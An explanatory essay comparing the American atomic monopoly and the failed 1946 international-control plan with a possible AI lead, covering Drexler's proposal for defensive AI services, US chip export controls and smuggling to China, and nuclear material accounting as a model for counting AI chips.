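# Why an AI Lead Differs from a Nuclear Monopoly for Building Security Regimes

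## The atomic monopoly and the proposal to use an AI lead for defence

The atomic monopoly is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when the United States was the only country that had built atomic bombs. During those years American officials proposed placing the bomb and the industry behind it under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The proposal was an attempt to build a security regime, a set of rules, inspections and shared defences that states keep to because it makes each of them safer. An arms race followed, and the number of nuclear weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

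Some people who study artificial intelligence think that a country with a lead in AI could do better. A lead here is the time a rival needs to reach the front-runner's current capability. They think this largely because an AI system can look for weaknesses, watch for cheating and help to block attacks, whereas a bomb can only be used to threaten. The engineer Eric Drexler gave an early and fairly full sketch of such defences in 2019, though he was concerned with a danger other than a rival state.

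### The offer of 1946

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on shared control. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces these proposals from the first memoranda to the final vote.

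In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada committed themselves to international control of atomic energy. They gave three reasons: the bomb's destructive power was unprecedented, no adequate military defence against it could exist, and no single nation could keep a monopoly of it. Because there was no defence to share, the Americans could offer other countries only a promise to give up the bomb and some help with atomic power. A month later the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, but insisted that on security matters it answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

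Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that worked out the American position. The committee gave the drafting to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which took them seven weeks, set out a plan that went well beyond inspection.

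The consultants started from the fact that atomic energy is dual-use, meaning that the same uranium and many of the same plants can lead to a power station or a bomb. If nations competed to develop it, even for peaceful ends, each would come most of the way to a weapon, and an agency that only policed them would have little hope of stopping them. The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority would own the mines, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on explosives. States could do the safer work under licence, with safeguards, which are accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of a controlled material to forbidden uses. Inspectors would not have to guess at anyone's intentions, because a national plant of the forbidden kind would itself be the warning. The Authority would also spread its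 plants and stockpiles among countries so that no state would start far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

The plan, soon known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, required the United States to accept from the outset that its monopoly could not last. International control would only end it sooner. The consultants divided the monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities, and proposed to release both in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures, which other governments would need just to understand the proposal, might cut as much as a year from a well-equipped rival's five-year effort. The facilities would stay on American soil during the transition, and the United States would not have to stop making bombs at the start. If the plan broke down halfway, the Americans would still be in a favourable position. That assurance helped make the plan tolerable in Washington, but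 it gave Soviet readers good reason to dislike it.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted a survey of raw materials as a first step, but his priority was punishing violators. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan (1946)*, he told the UN commission that "adequate defense does not exist" and that a state which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. He argued that no great power should be able to veto penalties against a violator when there was so little warning time.

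Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet response five days later. He proposed a treaty that banned atomic weapons, required countries to destroy any they had within three months, left each country to punish violations under its own laws, and kept the veto. Baruch wanted inspections to be working before the United States disarmed, while Gromyko wanted disarmament first, and neither government changed its position.

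On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for Congress, records that the commission still issued a second report in September 1947 and a third, admitting an impasse, in May 1948, before the talks were suspended in November 1949. By then the American monopoly had ended, because the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August.

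### Why the monopoly did not produce a regime

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes and removing one would probably have changed nothing. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised diplomacy would have succeeded.

One cause was the structure of the bargain. Any plan that moves by stages helps one side first, and the Americans would have learned about Soviet uranium from Baruch's opening survey before they gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its research and its secrecy about its ore, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Verification, or checking that the other party keeps an agreement, was another difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that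 would have given the Americans enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their survival.

It is also unclear how much either government wanted a deal. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, as Wu notes, and American planners were counting on the bomb to make up for having fewer troops. Many officials also believed that the monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage and that they could stay ahead in any race. Some of this confidence rested on bad information. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the size of the stockpile the following year.

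Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own papers, he and his foreign minister followed the UN talks closely, and Stalin even approved wording in favour of permanent inspection bodies inside the Security Council system. The paper attributes this to an effort to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A recollection that old is not conclusive, but it is consistent with Stalin's spending on the bomb programme at the time.

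One can put more of the blame on the Americans. Oppenheimer, who did much to write the original plan, thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation but not all of it. He called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*), and he faulted his government for not approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level. The idea survived in a weaker form as the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear activities but does not own them.

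This history offers some encouragement to anyone who hopes to do something similar with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world considered giving it up, and that a proposal which would normally have looked naive became official policy. Fear of the bomb and the recent experience of a terrible war made this possible. More discouragingly, they list parity between the two powers in nuclear and conventional arms among the changes that might have produced an agreement, because equals can more easily find a symmetrical bargain. If that is right, the American lead was partly an obstacle. They also warn that this is a single case, and that their evidence on Soviet thinking is thinner than on American thinking.

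### Drexler's proposal

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how people make AI. Developers build systems that do particular jobs, such as translation or engineering design, and AI takes over more and more of the work of building the next systems. Drexler argues that if this continues, the result is a growing collection of services that can together do whatever a general intelligence could do, including develop new services. He calls this comprehensive AI services, and argues for it against the familiar picture in which a single AI improves itself, surpasses everyone and takes control. None of the services needs to have goals for the world at large. For example, a translation system could contain a vast amount of knowledge about the world and still only translate.

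Defensive AI services, the part of the proposal that bears on security, are AI systems used for bounded protective tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws, monitoring or inspection. How far they can be limited to such tasks is open to dispute. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and that AI has no equivalent of the line between reactor fuel and bomb material. A service may therefore be defensive because of the task and limits people set for it, even though the underlying model could do many other things.

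Drexler also distinguishes a "superpower" from a "supercapability". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking or strategic planning, in which one agent exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, so only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, whoever else has it. Technology produces supercapabilities, but a superpower also requires everyone else to be far behind, which may not happen. For example, an American atomic bomb was just as destructive in 1950 as in 1948, but by 1950 the Soviet Union had tested one too.

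Drexler leaves open whether anyone will be that far ahead in AI. He describes AI research as spread over many independent groups, and thinks it could stay that way even when AI does most of the research. But he also allows that if steeply accelerating progress depended on tools that one developer kept to itself, the strongest capabilities could become concentrated in a developer far ahead of the rest. Concentration would make central control easier. If complementary capabilities were instead divided among several institutions, each would depend on the others and could see more of what they were doing.

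His case for defence depends on timing. Highly capable services, he argues, can exist before anyone has built a dangerous superintelligent agent. During that interval people could apply the services to security while nothing of similar ability was working against them, and this is what he means by "unopposed preparation". A hostile agent that appeared later would face defences designed by systems as capable as itself and backed by far greater resources. "In a prepared world, mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers", he writes. He lists four steps:

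1. AI systems compete in design contests, with a red team inventing attacks and a blue team inventing defences. The organisers can tilt the simulations towards the attackers and then give the real defences a large margin in resources. To be thorough, the contests would have to cover nearly every technology that an attacker could build.
2. People deploy the resulting security services early, before the threats arrive, and supply them with more equipment and computing power than they should need.
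3. Surveillance continues after that, with a focus on physical things. It has to gather enough information to put a reliable upper limit on what untrustworthy actors could do.
4. Security measures block the threats that surveillance finds. Crude measures might mean forceful intervention or tight limits on what people may own, and Drexler presumes that well-designed ones could be milder.

The proposal appeals partly because it might ease the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Drexler observes that much of what governments now call defence has offensive potential, and that deterrence depends on offensive weapons. He wants services that are impartial and actually defensive. He cites operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees as a small sign that strong defence is possible, although such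 proofs cover only the properties and assumptions written into them.

Others might apply Drexler's argument to a single state with an AI lead, but he is mainly answering the fear that superintelligent agents with alien goals will seize the world. He also mentions hostile actors more generally, though he has civilisation as a whole in mind when he writes of mobilising enormous resources. A single state that prepared in this way would face opposition from its rivals, who might see the third and fourth steps as the means to spy on them and then disarm them. Drexler rejects the idea of a benevolent AI that takes over the world partly because the attempt would provoke powerful actors to strike first. A front-runner that installed global surveillance without other states' consent could provoke the same reaction.

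Drexler sets aside the "thorny, path-dependent questions" of what people would want and do, and calls his account an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination". He leaves open who would run the services, under what law, and how different legal orders would coexist. The largest omission is how to get there. Powerful and cautious governments would have to see their interests as close enough to act together, which Drexler raises as a question for others to work on. The 1946 plan also broke down at this point.

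### The chain from a lead to a regime

Drexler's four steps assume that someone already has the means and freedom to carry them out. A lead gives its holder both only if several conditions hold, and the American atomic monopoly met only some of them.

The lead has to rest on something that its owner can control. The consultants of 1946 thought uranium met this condition. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Klyman and Piliero regard the need for scarce physical inputs as the one important similarity between AI and nuclear technology that helps those trying to control them. They estimate that the United States and China together accounted for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of compute in 2024.

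Rivals also have to believe that the lead exists. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, but a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given date, may be running in a private data centre where no foreign government can examine it. Its owner can demonstrate it, but a rival may learn what to build from a convincing demonstration, much as Acheson's committee feared that explaining its plan would save a rival some time.

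The lead also has to last long enough for people to design the defences, agree on the rules and put both in place. The consultants expected their Authority to take years to reach full operation, and the atomic monopoly lasted four years.

Rivals must also be unable to copy the technology, and AI looks much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download. A competitor can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing when reactors, centrifuges and scientists cross a border, but Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer has openly released a model, very little can stop its spread,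 and users can cheaply remove its built-in restrictions.

Someone must then be able to offer the lead in a bargain. Truman's government owned the bombs and the plants that made them. By contrast, firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A president who wanted to offer a company's model to a rival power would first need the company's consent or a law that made consent unnecessary.

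Finally, the leader has to be able to use its lead to make an offer that rivals prefer to racing. Zaidi and Dafoe see a difficulty here for AI. A nuclear power gains little from more weapons once it is sure it can retaliate after an attack, but nobody can yet identify a level of AI beyond which further progress is worth little, so a rival has less reason to settle. The leader could offer something new, though, by sharing tools that protect the rival's networks or help both sides check compliance with an agreement. It would also need to entrench defences and rules firmly enough that they outlast its lead. Otherwise, a rival that expects to catch up soon will be tempted to take the tools and wait.

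These conditions affect one another. A short lead might be enough if the defences were quick to install, and control over chips could lengthen it. The last condition is harder to compensate for, because a leader that met all the others would still depend on a rival's decision. Stalin received a formal offer while the American monopoly was still intact, but continued building his bomb.

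## Controlling the scarce input: uranium ore and advanced chips

The United States has twice tried to protect a technological lead by controlling something its rivals needed. During the Second World War it joined Britain in buying up uranium ore, and since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Soviet Union found enough ore anyway. China has had more trouble getting advanced chips, partly because they have to be manufactured rather than mined.

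### The Combined Development Trust

The American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust in June 1944 to buy uranium, and also thorium, which a reactor can turn into bomb material. Its chairman, Major General Leslie Groves, also directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He wanted to get ore for the project and keep it from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project sent the money through Groves's personal bank account so that Congress would not notice. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* puts his deposits for the Trust at $37.5 million between 1944 and 1947.

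The richest ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. The Trust bought 3.44 million pounds of Congolese ore in 1944 and obtained exclusive rights from the Belgian government. Dividing the ore was awkward even between allies. In July 1945 the committee that oversaw the Trust assigned all the ore to the United States until the war ended, and its British members pointed out in a *Memorandum on Allocation* that this left Britain with no reserve.

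Groves reported on the world's supplies on 3 December 1945, in a secret letter that the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945). The share that the Trust's group of nations controlled depended on which ore he counted:

| Ore | Share of the Trust's group | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing it | 97% | Not given |
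| Large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon work at a profit | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more if it ignored cost | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |

The Trust therefore had a near-monopoly of cheap ore and a minority share of the expensive kind. Groves still found this reassuring. He named the Soviet Union and possibly Sweden as the only countries that might soon challenge the group, and he judged Soviet resources "far inferior". He wrote that the Soviet Union in all probability could not use them unless it completely disregarded production costs. Minutes published by the State Department record a similar view that working the Soviet and Argentine deposits would take a revolution in extraction technique.

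Stalin did disregard the cost, and prisoners and conscripts were soon mining poor ore in Soviet Central Asia. He also had access to foreign ore that Groves did not mention in his letter. In 1945 Soviet physicists searching occupied Germany found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide, which helped fuel the first Soviet reactor. Groves had assumed that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project. In November 1945, days before Groves signed his letter, Czechoslovakia agreed to send the Soviet Union uranium from its mines at Jáchymov. Soviet managers then opened large mines across the border in Saxony, and in the late 1940s eastern Europe supplied more of the programme's uranium than mines inside the Soviet Union did.

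Uranium is also a common element. In its wartime search, the US Geological Survey (USGS) first looked for any material with more than 0.005 per cent uranium or thorium, and soon realised that there were billions of tons of such material. The revolution in extraction required only ordinary engineering. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects*, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced in December 1949, four months after the Soviet test, that it could process the low-grade ores of the Colorado Plateau. The Trust may have delayed the Soviet Union, which was short of uranium early in its programme, but it could not keep the Soviets from getting ore for long.

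### Where governments can interrupt the supply of chips

A few specialised companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries, carry out the stages of making an advanced AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, describes how restrictions at each stage affect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. Chinese factories use older machines and print the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to build its own advanced machines until after 2030.

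Fabrication is the next stage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, while Huawei depends increasingly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. This memory is Huawei's tightest bottleneck. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supplied it for Huawei's best chip of 2025, and Chinese manufacturers are still learning to make it in volume.

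Finally, a government can restrict the finished chip, which is the easiest thing to define in a rule and probably the easiest to smuggle.

### The rules since October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and connection speed. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designed versions with connections just slow enough to stay below the threshold. A year later the department dropped the connection-speed threshold and extended the rules to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which computed more slowly but had fast memory. In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory as well.

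Policy then became erratic. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of the H20 in April, but allowed them again in July. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the United States had to resume chip sales to get China to restart shipments of materials that American supply chains depended on.

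In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and may ship China no more than half the number it has sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Loveless notes in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* that the US government also takes a 25 per cent cut.

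Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive, who gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals mainly with Chinese companies renting chips in other countries, a practice that earlier rules had largely left unrestricted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small installation by current standards. The rule also requires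 licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to get AI chips made abroad. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, so the United States is relying more heavily on hardware controls.

In early December 2026, BIS still refuses by default to license sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but the H200 can still be sold there with a licence. Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. One would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, another would require companies to track exported chips, and the third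 would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and give allied governments 150 days to match them.

### Smuggling

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said no company could stop smuggling alone.

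Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) explains why it attracted suspicion. Three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a newly formed Singaporean firm took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, with the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it. Huang testified that he had not known of any diversion at the time.

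McGuire, who favours tighter controls, thinks the most important question was how many chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies, and Huang did not answer it. A billion dollars would buy about 25,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at Epoch AI's price of about $40,000 each, equal in computing power to about 62,000 H100s. The actual computing power would be lower because buyers also pay for servers and networking, and Megaspeed's early purchases would have been older chips. Even so, one intermediary with a few billion dollars could supply as much computing power as one of China's largest data centres.

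Smugglers also bring in parts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about 510,000 of them with foreign memory that Huawei either stockpiled or smuggled.

### How much computing power China has

Huawei's output is 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Epoch AI estimates 2026 output in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic, at 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of the estimated range. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its total could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, and in September 2026 it postponed plans to sell its AI chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips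 supply*).

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2.

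Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries if one of them spreads its chips more widely. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). China's total includes chips that it imported before the rules tightened, bought under licence or smuggled. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Outsiders know little about how China divides up its computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes this partly to cloud companies not having to identify their customers.

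Electricity constrains China less than chips do. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. That is over two-fifths of the American capacity, so China's much smaller share of AI computing is probably due to a shortage of chips.

### Why chips are easier to control than ore

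A government that needs uranium can look for more, and the Soviet Union could increase its supply by sending more people down more mines. Just as a country with low-grade ore can mine more of it, China can make weaker chips and connect more of them. One Huawei system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This costs more, but perhaps not prohibitively. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on Huawei's newest chip, and a government that ignored cost, as Stalin did, could pay the difference. But it could not quickly acquire the factories and experience needed to make enough memory, which limits how many of these chips Huawei can produce, however much the government spends.

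Nuclear and AI programmes also differ in how much of the scarce input they need. A bomb takes a fixed amount of material, and once the Soviet Union had enough for a few bombs, it hardly mattered that the United States controlled far more ore. AI developers can nearly always use more computing power, so a chip shortage still holds a country back after it has built its first good model. The difference is smaller if a rival wants only one particular ability, such as finding flaws in enemy software, because it then needs only enough chips for that.

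Chips also go out of date, whereas uranium keeps indefinitely. The H100, Nvidia's best chip when it began shipping in 2022, is already two generations old. Stockpiles run down as well, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign parts during 2026. A country under controls therefore has to find new supplies every few years. That gives the controls repeated chances to work, but a government has to keep them in place for many years, and American policy tightened, loosened and tightened again between April 2025 and November 2026.

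Part of the pressure to loosen export controls comes from the sellers. The Trust paid for the ore it kept from the Soviet Union, so Belgian mine owners made money, but export controls forbid companies to make a sale. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal, and Nvidia has lobbied against stricter laws. China can also retaliate. It used its hold over industrial materials to regain access to Nvidia's H20 chip, while the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to withhold in 1945.

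The Trust had the advantage of secrecy. Groves wanted his figures hidden even from American citizens, in case they tried to profit from them. BIS publishes its rules, so Chinese companies know what they need to replace. Controls on Nvidia also leave Huawei with customers who might otherwise have bought American chips. Huawei's production has nearly doubled in a year.

### Have the controls lengthened the lead?

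The case that export controls have worked starts with hardware. Chinese companies want more and better chips than they can get. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were acknowledging the gap at the start of 2026. SemiAnalysis found that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a model by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales have been far lower. Three million chips would cost $60 billion even at $20,000 each, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in its last quarter of shipments. But the Council's estimate shows how much China could gain if the United States stopped restricting sales.

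Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the leading American models while the controls were in force. They learned to serve more users with fewer chips, and according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The controls may have made Chinese companies more efficient and given them a reason to build an industry that no foreign government can cut off. It is hard to say how much of that industry exists because of the controls, since the Chinese government was already funding domestic chipmaking before 2022.

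The performance of Chinese models is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because the controls were so easy to get around. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation from American models, and reports that the US government and American AI companies moved against all three in November 2026. If Chinese developers keep pace over the next year or two with less of this help, the case against the controls will be much stronger. For now, the controls have very probably widened the gap in computing power, but their effect on the gap between models is uncertain.

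Control over chips also gives the United States something to bargain with, as the promise of atomic plants did in 1946. It has already made such trades, letting Nvidia sell the H20 while seeking industrial materials from China, and approving the H200 after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, with a share of the revenue for the US government. The published terms for the H200 include checks on buyers and remote users, but no limits on what China may do with AI and no inspection of its models. Selling more chips now would leave the United States with less to offer if it later wanted such limits or inspections.

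## Counting the material: plutonium accounts and computing accounts

If the United States did trade chips for limits on how China uses them, it would need a way to check that China kept to the limits, and China would want to check on the United States in return. Nuclear inspectors, who have long had a similar problem, keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, compare what a plant should have with what it has, and ask about any difference. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would apply a similar method to computing power. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but it is much harder to say how many are dangerous.

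### How inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides nuclear sites into areas, and the operator of each area measures its whole stock from time to time, usually once a year. Inspectors check the result with an equation, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives in symbols and which amounts to this:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

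Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, sends out 7,900 kg and ends it with 560 kg. It should have 600 kg, so 40 kg is unaccounted for.

If the plant handled only countable items, such as bundles of fuel rods, the answer should have been zero, and inspectors would want to know why it was not. But a reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, so it handles liquids and powders. Some plutonium sticks to the equipment and some leaves with the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. The IAEA expects the balance to be uncertain by about 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 25 per cent at a store of nuclear waste.

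The IAEA decides how much nuclear material matters using a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which nobody can rule out a state making a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that these figures are not the minimum a bomb needs, though people often assume they are, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

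A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1 per cent measurement error is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 40 kg in the example would fall within that error, even though it would be enough for five bombs by the IAEA's measure.

Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising an alarm, and the IAEA's traditional standard allows false alarms no more than 5 per cent of the time. If one standard deviation is 80 kg, the threshold has to be a shortfall of about 132 kg. A state that took 8 kg during the year would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a state that took nothing. It would have to take about 263 kg before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) cites a similar calculation by Marvin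 Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which gave 246 kg for Japan's Rokkasho plant. Rokkasho is designed to handle 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the campaign group SRS Watch (2023), so the 8-tonne example is only a little larger than a real plant.

Real plants have had this problem. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the unaccounted-for plutonium had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck in the equipment but at first refused to cut the equipment open. It took two more years and $100 million to get the figure below 10 kg. At a reprocessing plant on the same site, Japanese officials announced a shortfall of 206 kg in January 2003 and reduced it to 59 kg that April. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the science ministry blamed a computational error. In Britain, a pipe at the Thorp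 plant leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium for some eight months before anyone noticed, and the accountants noticed before the safety staff did. There is no sign of theft in these cases, but they show how long a large discrepancy can go unexplained.

The accounts also have to reveal a diversion quickly. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, plutonium oxide in one to three weeks, and the plutonium in used fuel in one to three months. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. According to Lyman, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

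A yearly stocktaking cannot meet a one-month goal, so inspectors make extra visits and use seals and cameras in between. A seal may be a loop of wire or optical fibre that runs through the lid of a container, so opening the lid leaves evidence. Electronic seals also record each opening. If a seal is intact and the cameras show nothing odd, the inspectors can trust their last measurement. Otherwise they have to measure again, because a broken seal does not prove that any material is missing.

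Finally, inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory. Analysts can examine single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mixture of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) shows what kinds of material people have handled at the site, and sometimes reveals undeclared work. The IAEA has relied more on such methods since the 1990s, when it discovered that some states whose accounts seemed good also had nuclear activities at undeclared sites.

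### A register of chips

Researchers were working on an AI equivalent by 2023. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are working on, which an inspector could later compare with the developer's records of its training runs. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) studied how nuclear treaties were verified and concluded that, with enough preparation, an AI treaty need not be harder to verify than a nuclear one. Both papers mainly concern AI that takes thousands of specialised chips to train.

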